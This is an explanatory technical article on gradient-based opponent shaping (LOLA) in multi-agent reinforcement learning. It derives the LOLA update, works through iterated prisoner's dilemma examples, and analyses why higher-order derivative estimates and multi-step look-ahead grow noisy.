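# The limits of gradient-based opponent shaping: noisy higher-order derivatives, short horizons and assumed learning rules

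## What is gradient-based opponent shaping, and what does it assume?

Gradient-based opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn from reward while acting in the same environment. Most learning agents improve their behaviour against the others' current behaviour. A shaping agent also calculates how its own behaviour will alter what the others learn next, and adjusts that behaviour to steer their learning to its benefit. An "opponent" is any other agent, including one the shaping agent would benefit from cooperating with.

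*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first gradient-based opponent-shaping method, and tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), a repeated game in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. Two LOLA agents mostly learned to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, while ordinary learners learned to defect. Each LOLA agent was trained to maximize only its own reward, and the algorithm contained no rule about reciprocity.

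Researchers are interested in opponent shaping because many situations are neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of negotiations between buyers and sellers in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Self-interested learners in such games often reach outcomes that are poor for everyone. Opponent shaping can lead them to better outcomes, but it can also be used to exploit them.

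### Two learners and a dilemma

Each agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A list of adjustable numbers, the agent's parameters, determines the policy. θ₁ denotes agent 1's parameters, and θ₂ denotes agent 2's. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is agent 1's expected return, the total reward it can expect when a reward one round later counts for a fraction γ of the same reward now. V₂(θ₁, θ₂) is the same quantity for agent 2. Both returns depend on both lists of parameters, so neither agent can judge a policy without knowing what the other is doing.

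The simplest way to learn is gradient ascent. The gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how steeply V₁ rises or falls as each of agent 1's parameters increases, and the agent takes a small step uphill:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the step size. An agent that learns this way while treating θ₂ as fixed is a *naive learner*. If agent 2 also learns this way, then at every step each agent wrongly treats the other's parameters as fixed.

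The payoffs in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used are as follows, with agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

These numbers traditionally represent years in prison. Suppose that in a single round, agent 1 cooperates with probability α and agent 2 with probability β. From the table, agent 1's expected payoff is 2β − α − 2. Its slope in α is −1 whatever β is, so a naive learner always moves towards defection. The same holds for agent 2, so they end at −2 each, although they could have got −1 each by both cooperating.

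Repeating the game opens other possibilities, provided that the players can remember earlier rounds. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) points out that an agent can reward past cooperation only if it remembers whether cooperation occurred. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a memory of one round, so five probabilities fully describe a policy: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

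Tit-for-tat is one such policy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who defects against it once and then returns to cooperating gains one point immediately (0 instead of −1) but loses two points in the next round (−3 instead of −1). With γ = 0.96, the value in the 2017 experiments, the discounted loss is 1.92 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich list other advantages of the strategy: habitual defectors cannot exploit it for long, it cooperates with other tit-for-tat players, it allows a return to cooperation after an accidental defection, and it is easy to explain to a partner.

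Naive learners seldom find the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives formulas that explain why. It describes each player by two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who always defects or always cooperates. In the paper's game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Setting c = 1 and b = 2 and subtracting two from every payoff gives the payoffs in the table.

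For each extra time agent 1 cooperates, it loses 1 point and agent 2 responds with r₂ extra acts of cooperation, each worth 2 points to agent 1. Cooperating more therefore raises agent 1's score only when r₂ is greater than one half. If p and q are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only one policy in eight has an r that high, so a naive learner most likely starts with a partner against whom defecting scores higher. It then lowers its own p and q, and its partner does the same.

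The formulas also show why further naive learning is not a reliable remedy. Against a fixed opponent of this two-number kind, agent 1's policy affects its long-run payoff only through how often it cooperates overall. For a given overall rate, it earns the same however differently it treats cooperators and defectors. Reciprocity itself can therefore raise agent 1's payoff only by changing what the opponent learns, and the naive gradient leaves that effect out.

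Naive learners tend strongly toward mutual defection, but they don't always end there. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that even in the one-memory repeated game, always-defect equilibria can attract learners more robustly than cooperative ones. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 purely selfish gradient learners. The population ended in unconditional defection when all of them learned at the same rate, but it settled on a forgiving variant of tit-for-tat when learning rates varied enough, because the slow learners stayed highly reciprocal while the fast ones changed. A game with just two learners has no such group of slow reciprocators.

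### Deriving the LOLA update

Suppose that agent 2 is about to take one naive step:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The number η is the *look-ahead rate*, the step size that agent 1 assumes for agent 2. A LOLA agent maximises the return it would get after that step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Agent 1's parameters enter this expression twice, directly as the first argument and indirectly through Δθ₂, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 plays. The indirect dependence makes shaping possible.

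If the assumed step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with its straight-line approximation around the current θ₂:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The added product is the change in agent 1's return that agent 2's step would cause. Agent 1 now differentiates with respect to its own parameters. The product rule yields three terms:

∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

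The leftmost is the *naive term*, the ordinary gradient. The middle one is the *prediction term*, which corrects the naive gradient for the coming change in agent 2's parameters. The last is the *shaping term*. It contains ∇₁∇₂V₂, a table of mixed second derivatives with a row for each of agent 1's parameters and a column for each of agent 2's. In the five-probability dilemma, this table has 25 entries.

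Foerster and colleagues dropped the prediction term. They wanted to concentrate on shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they left the effect of the omitted term to future work (it turned out to matter for stability). The update they published is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

In the shaping term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains or loses when agent 2's parameters change. The mixed derivative measures how agent 2's learning step changes with agent 1's parameters. Their product gives the change in agent 1's policy that would shift agent 2's next step to agent 1's advantage. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), the blog post that announced the method, explains the two factors with a learner called Alice, who adjusts her policy so that Bob's next update raises her reward.

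Wolfe and Plotkin's two-number policies make a LOLA step simple enough to work out by hand, though their paper does not study shaping. If both agents start at p = q = 0.5, each cooperates half the time regardless of what the other did. The naive gradient for each is −0.5 in p and −0.5 in q, so naive updates would move both towards defection. Agent 1 gains 1 point per round for each unit increase in either of agent 2's probabilities, so both components of the factor ∇₂V₁ are 1.

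The mixed derivative measures how agent 2's gradient changes with agent 1's parameters. If agent 1 raises its p by a small amount ε, agent 2's gradient changes from (−0.5, −0.5) to (−0.5 + 0.5ε, −0.5 + 1.5ε), so agent 2 moves towards defection more slowly. If agent 1 instead raises its q by ε, agent 2's gradient becomes (−0.5 − 1.5ε, −0.5 − 0.5ε), and it moves towards defection faster. These effects add up to a shaping term of +2η for p and −2η for q, which pushes agent 1 towards tit-for-tat by making it reward cooperation more and forgive defection less.

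With a look-ahead rate of η = 0.5, the competing updates give agent 1 these directions:

| Update | Terms used | Push on p | Push on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | naive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Policy prediction | naive, prediction | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| LOLA as published in 2017 | naive, shaping | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| LOLA with nothing dropped | all three | +0.75 | −1.75 |

Only the updates with the shaping term raise p. With a step size δ of 0.1, the 2017 update moves agent 1 from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.35), which raises its r from 0 to 0.2. A few more steps in that direction would take r past one half, where a naive opponent starts to profit from cooperating. At this starting point, the 2017 update raises p only if the look-ahead rate η is above 0.25. Below that, the naive term outweighs the shaping term and both of agent 1's numbers move towards defection, p more slowly than the other.

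Opponent shaping does not work in the one-round game. Agent 2's payoff is 2α − β − 2, so its slope in β is −1 whatever agent 1 does, and the mixed derivative is zero. Agent 1 can influence agent 2's learning only if agent 1's policy can depend on agent 2's earlier actions.

### Exact form and Taylor form

LOLA does not need the Taylor expansion. In its *exact form*, the agent differentiates V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly, evaluating its return at the point where the assumed step would put the opponent. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) compares the two versions. They nearly agree when the look-ahead rate η is small. As η grows, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate wherever V₁ curves, and the two can give different updates. (They coincide in the worked example because V₁ is linear in agent 2's numbers when agent 1 ignores the past.) The exact form also includes the effect of the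 prediction term, because no terms are dropped from the derivative.

The original experiments used the Taylor form. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) later switched to direct differentiation, which made it possible to simulate more than one step of opponent learning. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues used the label "LOLA-Ex" for agents with access to exact derivatives of the return instead of estimates from sampled play. Despite the label, those agents still followed the Taylor update, with its dropped term, rather than the exact form.

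According to *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), an agent can shape any opponent whose internal state changes by a differentiable rule, by differentiating through that rule. LOLA is a special case in which the state is the opponent's parameters and the rule is a gradient step. The 2026 method applies the same calculation to an opponent's beliefs, which change by Bayesian updating.

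### Predicting a step and changing it

Looking ahead at the opponent's learning is an older idea than LOLA. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) had each player forecast the other's strategy after a short gradient step and compute its own gradient against that forecast. They proved that in two-player, two-action games this brings the strategies to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The result also holds when only one player uses the method and the other follows plain gradient ascent, as long as the forecast reaches only a short way ahead.

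Zhang and Lesser's player computes the opponent's step and treats it as a constant when responding, whereas a LOLA agent treats the step as a function of its own policy and differentiates through it. Policy prediction therefore keeps the prediction term in the derivation but has no shaping term.

That omission decides the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, so Zhang and Lesser's method is guaranteed to converge to it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) named this older method LookAhead and also tested it on the iterated game, where LookAhead agents mostly defected while LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat.

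Letcher and colleagues also raise a problem with LOLA's objective. When both players update simultaneously, agent 2 can respond only to agent 1's current parameters, but the objective is written as if agent 2 could respond to the parameters agent 1 is still choosing. Policy prediction describes a simultaneous step more literally. LOLA can be defended on the grounds that learning continues, so agent 2 will next learn against the policy agent 1 adopts now. That defence seems sound, but it relies on future updates that the one-step formula does not represent.

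### What the 2017 experiments found

In the five-probability game there is a closed formula for the return. The two policies fix the chances of each outcome in the opening round, p₀, and a matrix P of chances for passing from one outcome to the next. With r₁ = (−1, −3, 0, −2) for agent 1's payoffs and I for the identity matrix,

V₁ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r₁

Agents can differentiate this expression without playing any rounds, so the experiment tests the learning rule free of sampling noise. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents this way. They report tit-for-tat in 81.0% of cases for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. The mean reward per round was −1.06 for LOLA, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and −1.98 for the naive learners, close to the −2 of full defection.

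The reward figures are safer to rely on than the tit-for-tat percentages. If a fifth of the naive pairs had settled into mutual tit-for-tat, their mean reward would have been about −1.8. The percentage presumably counts partial agreement, since an agent that always defects matches tit-for-tat wherever tit-for-tat would also defect. Either way, the gap between the two kinds of learner is large, and Letcher and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, saw the same pattern a year later over 300 runs.

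When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Two naive learners got −1.99 each in the same set of runs, so the naive learner also did better against LOLA than against another naive learner. The benefit extended beyond cooperation to iterated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ. LOLA agents settled on the equilibrium of playing each side half the time in 98.8% of cases, while naive learners never did.

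These successes came in a game where each player has only five parameters and a formula gives the return. The usual next test is the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich devised and Foerster and colleagues adopted. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid that holds one coin at a time, randomly red or blue. An agent picks up the coin by stepping onto it, and a new one appears elsewhere. Any coin is worth 1 point to the agent that takes it, but if it is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Two agents that take coins of either colour average zero points, while two that each take only their own colour together gain 1 point per coin and lose none.

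The dilemma is the same, but cooperating and defecting are now sequences of moves. The policies are neural networks that take the grid as input. No formula gives V₁ as a function of their weights, so an agent has to estimate the derivatives of V₁ from play.

### Three assumptions in the formula

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) name three limitations of LOLA in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* and write that LOLA's later refinements share the core ones. Each of the three corresponds to a part of LOLA's update rule.

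The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a mixed second derivative, and the method assumes that agent 1 can obtain a usable value for it. Outside small games, agent 1 has to estimate that value from noisy samples.

Using a single opponent update, Δθ₂, assumes that looking one learning step ahead is enough, so the calculation can leave out whatever the opponent learns afterwards.

Modelling the opponent's update as η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂) assumes that the opponent is a naive learner and that agent 1 knows the opponent's parameters, payoffs and step size.

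That last assumption combines several pieces of knowledge about the opponent, and each can fail separately. The opponent may be a naive learner but use a different learning rate, which is why *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) treats the assumed and real rates as separate quantities. It may be a LOLA agent itself, in which case the assumed step has the wrong form. Or its parameters may be hidden, a case for which Foerster and colleagues already tried fitting a model to the opponent's observed moves. In a November 2026 survey of the field, Lee and colleagues still describe the hand-derived shaping rules from LOLA onwards as requiring the opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

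## Why do the derivative estimates get noisier as shaping gets deeper?

Outside small games, an agent has to estimate LOLA's mixed second derivative, ∇₁∇₂V₂, from episodes of play. These estimates can vary widely even when they are correct on average. Their variance grows with each additional derivative and, for a different reason, with each additional learning step the agent simulates.

### Estimating a slope from play

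The usual method estimates the slope of an agent's return with respect to every parameter from one set of episodes. The agent could instead nudge one parameter at a time, play again and compare the results, but a neural network can have thousands of parameters, and each comparison would be noisy.

Let τ stand for the record of one episode, meaning every situation and action in its T rounds, and let R₁(τ) be agent 1's discounted reward in that episode. The expected return weights each possible record by its probability:

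V₁ = Σ P(τ) R₁(τ)

Agent 1's parameters affect how likely a record is, but not how much reward it contains, so only P(τ) needs differentiating. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Hence ∇₁P = P ∇₁log P, and

∇₁V₁ = Σ P(τ) R₁(τ) ∇₁log P(τ) = E[R₁S₁]

Here E denotes an average over episodes, and S₁ is short for ∇₁log P(τ), agent 1's *score*. P(τ) is a product of the environment's probabilities and both players' action probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, and only agent 1's own actions contribute to the slope in θ₁:

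S₁ = Σₜ ∇₁log π₁(uₜ | sₜ)

π₁(uₜ | sₜ) is the probability that agent 1's policy gives to action uₜ in situation sₜ. Agent 1 can estimate the gradient of its expected return by playing some episodes, multiplying the return by the score in each, and averaging the products. This *score-function estimator*, also known as REINFORCE, doesn't require knowing the environment's rules, because the environment's transition probabilities drop out of the score.

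A high return counts in favour of every action in the episode, including the many that did not affect it. The contributions from those actions cancel out only over many episodes.

Foerster and colleagues extended the method to LOLA's mixed derivative. Differentiating P in θ₂ brings down agent 2's score, S₂. Differentiating again in θ₁ brings down S₁ and leaves S₂ alone, because agent 2's action probabilities in a given situation don't depend on θ₁. The result is

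∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[R₂ S₁S₂ᵀ]

which is exact on average. A reward can depend only on actions up to its own round, so they wrote the estimator reward by reward:

∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ (Σ ∇₁log π₁) (Σ ∇₂log π₂)ᵀ ]

where rₜ is agent 2's reward in round t and both inner sums run over all rounds up to t. For a reward in the 150th round, each inner sum has 150 terms. Their product has 22,500, one for each pairing of an action by agent 1 with an action by agent 2. Some pairings carry information, such as a defection by agent 2 and agent 1's reply a round later. Most are noise.

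A third derivative adds another sum over the past, which turns the 22,500 pairs into almost 3.4 million triples. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, attribute the high variance of higher-derivative estimates to these nested sums. They add that the quantities being estimated shrink near a local optimum, so the relative noise is greatest when learning has nearly finished.

### A worked example with nothing to learn

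Suppose two players each make 150 independent choices between heads and tails. Each player has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing heads, which is set to zero to give even odds. Both receive a return of 1 at the end, whatever they chose. All the true derivatives are zero, so any nonzero estimate is noise.

For each choice, the slope of the log probability is +½ for heads and −½ for tails. A player's score is the sum of these slopes over 150 choices. Its variance is 150 × ¼ = 37.5, and its standard deviation is about 6.1. The return is 1, so the score is also the single-episode estimate of the first derivative.

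The single-episode estimate of the mixed second derivative is S₁S₂. The two scores are independent with mean zero, so the variance of their product is the product of their variances, which gives a standard deviation of 37.5. For a third derivative, taken twice in agent 1's parameter and once in agent 2's, the estimate is (S₁² − 37.5)S₂. The subtracted 37.5 comes from the second differentiation in θ₁, which also acts on agent 1's score.

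Averaging n episodes divides the standard deviation by √n, and the quotient is called the standard error.

| Derivative | Estimate from one episode | Standard deviation | Episodes for a standard error of 1 | Standard error with 4,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | S₁ | 6.1 | 38 | 0.10 |
| Mixed second | S₁S₂ | 37.5 | 1,400 | 0.59 |
| Third | (S₁² − 37.5)S₂ | 324 | 105,000 | 5.1 |
| Fourth, twice in each | (S₁² − 37.5)(S₂² − 37.5) | 2,794 | 7.8 million | 44 |

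The number of episodes needed grows with the episode length T, roughly in proportion to T for a first derivative, T² for a second and T³ for a third. With 25 choices per episode instead of 150, the counts in the first three rows would fall to about 6, 39 and 470.

Discounting shortens the effective episode. With γ = 0.96, all future rewards together carry about as much weight as 25 undiscounted rounds, and a reward 150 rounds ahead counts for 0.2% as much as an immediate one. Foerster and colleagues chose that fairly high value because cooperation requires long horizons. In matching pennies, where long horizons weren't needed, a lower value made learning more stable. When the goal is reciprocity, there is therefore a limit to how far γ can be lowered to reduce noise.

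The example omits the standard remedy, a *baseline* value that the agent subtracts from the return before multiplying by the scores. Subtracting a constant leaves the estimate's average unchanged because the scores and their products average zero. Here a baseline of 1 would remove all the noise at every order, so the table shows how estimation amplifies the part of the return that a baseline misses. If that part is unpredictable and has a standard deviation of 0.1, every standard deviation in the table shrinks tenfold and every episode count a hundredfold, but the third derivative still needs about 75 times as many episodes as the second. The 2017 formula for the first derivative includes a baseline, but the formula for the mixed derivative does not.

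### Higher orders of LOLA need higher derivatives

"Deeper" shaping can mean modelling the opponent as a more sophisticated learner. First-order LOLA assumes a naive opponent, whose step is a first derivative, and differentiating that step gives a second derivative. Second-order LOLA assumes a first-order LOLA opponent, whose step contains a second derivative, and differentiating that step gives a third. In general, LOLA of order n needs derivatives of order n + 1, so each additional order is one row further down the table.

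Foerster and colleagues considered the third-order terms too noisy to estimate from play, so they tried second-order LOLA only with exact values. In that test, on the prisoner's dilemma, two first-order LOLA agents averaged −1.04 per round each. When one of them switched to second-order LOLA, both did worse, with the switching agent averaging −1.17 and its partner −1.14. There was therefore no known benefit in this game for noisy estimates to prevent. Separately, higher orders can diverge even with exact gradients.

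### More look-ahead steps multiply matrices

An agent can also look deeper by simulating more of the opponent's learning. It assumes a naive opponent throughout but follows it for K steps instead of one:

θ₂(k+1) = θ₂(k) + η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂(k))

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats LOLA as the one-step case of this scheme and groups it with methods that tune a single agent's learning by differentiating through its updates. The derivative these methods use is called a *meta-gradient*.

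Let D(k) be the table of derivatives of the opponent's k-th parameters with respect to agent 1's. It starts at zero, because agent 1 can't affect where the opponent begins. Differentiating the update gives

D(k+1) = D(k)(I + ηH(k)) + ηM(k)

M(k) is the mixed derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ at step k. H(k) is the Hessian ∇₂∇₂V₂, the table of second derivatives of the opponent's return in its own parameters, and I is the identity matrix. After one step only ηM(0) remains, which is the factor in LOLA's shaping term. After three steps,

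D(3) = ηM(0)(I + ηH(1))(I + ηH(2)) + ηM(1)(I + ηH(2)) + ηM(2)

Each later learning step multiplies agent 1's influence on an early step by a factor I + ηH, the *Jacobian* of that later step. If the opponent has a single parameter, fifty factors of 1.1 multiply to about 117, and fifty factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.005. Extra steps don't require derivatives above second order, so they don't move the agent down the table.

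Whether early influence fades or grows depends on how the opponent's return curves. Near a peak it curves downwards, H is negative, and early influence fades. Where it curves upwards, learning moves similar policies further apart and early influence grows. *One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the Hessian is the same at every step, the product explodes when any eigenvalue of ηH (its stretching factor along one direction) lies outside the range from −2 to 0. Below −2, each learning step overshoots the peak by more than the last.

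A small difference in an opponent's parameters can both grow and shrink within one run of learning. Suppose the opponent's only parameter is the log odds of cooperating, and its return rises in proportion to its probability of cooperating, c, as it might against a partner who reciprocates strongly. If it learns in small steps, the parameter changes at a speed proportional to c(1 − c). A small early difference in the parameter then grows about 25-fold as c rises from 1% to 50%, and shrinks by the same factor as c rises from 50% to 99%. The size of a multi-step shaping gradient can thus depend heavily on where in this transition the look-ahead stops.

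### Every simulated step adds its own noise

Those factors came from exact derivatives. An agent that works from samples needs new episodes for each simulated step, because the opponent's policy changes at every step. Liu and colleagues analyse an estimator that uses samples to estimate the opponent's gradient, the mixed derivative and the Hessian at each step. Fifty steps at 4,000 episodes each would take 200,000 episodes for a single update by agent 1, even if the three estimates shared episodes.

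The coin-choosing example shows how errors in the Hessian accumulate. A single-episode estimate of a player's own second derivative, H, has a standard deviation of about 53. With 4,000 episodes per step and a look-ahead rate η of 0.1, the error in one factor 1 + ηH has a standard deviation of 0.084. If the true factor is 1 at all fifty steps and the errors are independent, the product of the factors has a standard deviation of 0.65. With 400 episodes per step, the standard deviation rises about threefold for each factor, to 0.26, but about eightfold for the product, to 5.3.

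Products of random factors also have skewed distributions. If each of fifty factors is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, their product averages exactly 1. But a typical product, with 25 of each, is less than 0.001, and the average reaches 1 only because a few products are enormous. An agent could therefore get many tiny gradient estimates in a row, as if it had no influence, and then one large enough to push its policy far in the wrong direction.

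*HRM-Text* (2026) reports measurements of this kind in a text model that runs its computation in loops. Gradients computed through all the loops were often about the same size as those computed through only the last few, but occasionally they were much larger. The loops are not learning steps, so these measurements support only the part of the argument about multiplying Jacobians.

Noise can also make an estimate wrong on average, which Liu and colleagues call *compositional bias*. Agent 1 needs the slope of its return at the point the opponent's expected step would reach, but it evaluates the slope at the point a noisy step reaches. If the return curves, the average of the slopes at scattered points can differ from the slope at the average point.

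For instance, suppose agent 1's return is proportional to the opponent's chance of cooperating, and the expected step takes the opponent's log odds to 2, where the slope of that chance is 0.105. If sampling noise puts the log odds at 0 half the time and at 4 the other half, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.018, which average 0.134. The estimate is then 27% too high on average. Averaging over more repetitions of the same procedure doesn't reduce this bias, but making the step less noisy does. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the bias that falls only with the square root of the number of episodes used to estimate each step.

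Another bias arises because standard software computes Hessians incorrectly from sampled play. This bias is absent with one look-ahead step, which involves no Hessian, but it can compound with each additional step.

The 2017 update avoids compositional bias because its Taylor form takes every derivative at the opponent's current parameters. But it still multiplies estimates of ∇₂V₁ and the mixed derivative, and if both come from the same episodes, correlated errors can bias the product.

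### Which opponent step should the agent differentiate?

Liu and colleagues measure error against an opponent that follows its true expected gradient. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) object that a real learner follows the gradient estimated from the finite batch of episodes it has just played. They argue for differentiating that sampled step, and they show that using an estimate of the expected Hessian then adds bias instead of removing it.

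Their alternative requires a *sampling correction*, which accounts for how a change in parameters alters the episodes the learner is likely to see. The correction contains the score of the entire batch, so its variance grows with the learner's batch size, even though a larger batch makes the learner's own step steadier.

Some of the single agents that Vuorio and colleagues studied can omit the correction and accept the bias, but a shaping agent can't. Once agent 2's batch of episodes is fixed, agent 2's estimated gradient depends only on θ₂, so agent 1 can influence it only by affecting which episodes occur.

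Multiplying out the correction to first order in the look-ahead rate gives, for a batch of N episodes, N products that pair the two players' scores from the same episode and N² − N that pair scores from different episodes. Only the same-episode products carry information about shaping. The others average zero and add noise. In the coin-choosing example, keeping all the products would leave the standard deviation at 37.5 however large the batch, whereas keeping only the same-episode products reduces it to 0.59 with 4,000 episodes.

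LOLA's estimator contains only the same-episode products because LOLA assumes that the opponent takes its expected step. Real learners take noisy steps, but for a single small step, LOLA's simplification removes a lot of noise from the estimate and changes little else. The simplification is harder to justify when the simulated steps are larger or more numerous, because the noise in each step then affects where the opponent ends up.

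### How much does the noise matter in practice?

Foerster and colleagues ran the iterated prisoner's dilemma both with exact derivatives and with estimates from batches of 4,000 episodes. The table gives their tit-for-tat measure and the mean reward per round, with its standard deviation over 50 training runs in brackets.

| Pair of learners | Exact derivatives | Sampled derivatives |
|---|---|---|
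| Naive | 20.8%, −1.98 (0.14) | 20.0%, −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA | 81.0%, −1.06 (0.19) | 66.4%, −1.17 (0.34) |

Sampling reduced the LOLA agents' rate of tit-for-tat by about 15 percentage points and made their results less consistent, while the naive learners' results hardly changed. That fits the theory, since only LOLA uses second derivatives. But the comparison probably makes first-derivative estimates look more reliable than they are, because even a crude gradient leads naive learners to mutual defection, and cooperation is harder to reach.

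One-step shaping can work despite the noise, at least with thousands of episodes per update. In matching pennies, LOLA reached the equilibrium in 93.2% of cases with sampled derivatives and 98.8% with exact ones. In the Coin Game, where exact derivatives are not available, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

The clearest measurements of noise at longer look-aheads come from a single-agent experiment. Bonnet and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Snake while a meta-gradient adjusted settings of its learning rule, such as the discount factor. They varied how many future updates the meta-gradient passed through and scaled the noise so that its standard deviation was 1 for a single update.

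| Look-ahead steps | Standard deviation of the meta-gradient | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (settings fixed) | – | 67 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 85 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 114 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 97 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 86 |

Looking ahead ten steps worked about as well as looking ahead one. In a simpler problem, where the researchers averaged 256 meta-gradients per update, looking further ahead made learning faster and better, so the extra steps did contain useful information. Without that averaging, noise cancelled the benefit. Matching the one-step noise level at ten steps would take about 550 times as many samples, because the number needed grows with the square of the gradient estimate's standard deviation.

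The returns are averages over only three training runs, and the one-step result varied a good deal between them. The noise figures don't show how much the meta-gradient itself grew with more steps, so part of the increase may reflect a larger gradient. Over this range, the standard deviation rose somewhat faster than in proportion to the number of steps, but much more slowly than the exponential growth that repeated multiplication by a large factor would cause. Vuorio and colleagues tested a much longer horizon on a simple problem of choosing between options with unknown rewards. Their unbiased estimator, which covered 79 steps and included the sampling correction, had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than a one-step estimator without the correction. They note that the one-step gradient was also about ten times smaller than the true one, which explains part of the gap.

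Derivative estimates can also have errors that don't come from sampling. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) analyses algorithms that approach a solution step by step. Differentiating through the steps eventually gives the right derivative of the solution, but the computed derivative can first move away from the right value. Leaving the earliest steps out of the derivative reduces this error and saves memory. The error matters when a shaper uses a limited look-ahead to approximate the opponent's final response. If the shaper only needs the effect of the next few steps, differentiating through exactly those steps is correct.

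Depth remains a problem even when a method avoids second derivatives of the return. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* differentiates through Bayes' rule, whose Jacobian has a simple exact formula. But the agent still has to estimate what the observer sees, and the paper's error bounds show a tradeoff between longer look-ahead and the accuracy of that estimate.

Other researchers who differentiate through learning now design their methods to limit or avoid this problem. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) reports that its training is sensitive to the number of steps it differentiates through. Its training ends an episode when a weight passes a safety limit, mainly to stop the gradients from exploding or vanishing. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), which trains neural networks to update other networks, cites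 the same instability and estimates its gradients by perturbing parameters and comparing the outcomes.

Recent papers on opponent shaping describe this problem more often than they measure it. Lee and colleagues, for instance, write that gradients through long sequences of updates can explode, and that differentiating through the opponent's learning as well makes this worse. For this reason, they train their own method without differentiating through learning, but they don't measure how the noise in a shaping gradient grows with look-ahead. Estimates of how large the effect is between two learners therefore rely largely on the algebra and the single-agent results.

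*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) still uses one-step shaping. Its "manipulator" agents influence what other agents learn by differentiating through one gradient step of those agents' learning. It computes the higher-order derivatives with the estimator that Farquhar and colleagues designed to reduce the noise in them.

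## How far do better derivative estimators help?

Researchers who train neural networks usually write down an objective and let a deep-learning library differentiate it. This used to fail for opponent shaping because the objectives in common use had correct first derivatives but wrong second derivatives. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues published DiCE, the Infinitely Differentiable Monte Carlo Estimator, which a library can differentiate correctly any number of times. They used it to build a new version of LOLA that learned from far smaller batches than the original. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the estimator.

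### Why a surrogate loss fails at the second derivative

A library cannot differentiate an average over sampled play directly, because the sampled actions are plain data with no link back to the parameters. The usual workaround is a *surrogate loss*, a formula that has the right slope. For an outcome x with probability p(x; θ) and payoff f(x, θ), it is

f̂ log p + f

The hat means the library treats that copy of the payoff as a fixed number. Differentiating gives f̂ ∇log p + ∇f, which is the score-function estimator plus the direct effect of θ on the payoff. This equals the correct gradient on average.

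The fixed copy makes the next derivative wrong. The payoff that multiplies ∇log p also depends on θ, but the library treats it as constant and so omits the term ∇f ∇log p.

Foerster and colleagues show the size of the error with a single biased coin. It lands heads with probability θ, and it pays 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The expected payoff is

θ(1 − θ) + (1 − θ)(1 + θ) = 1 + θ − 2θ²

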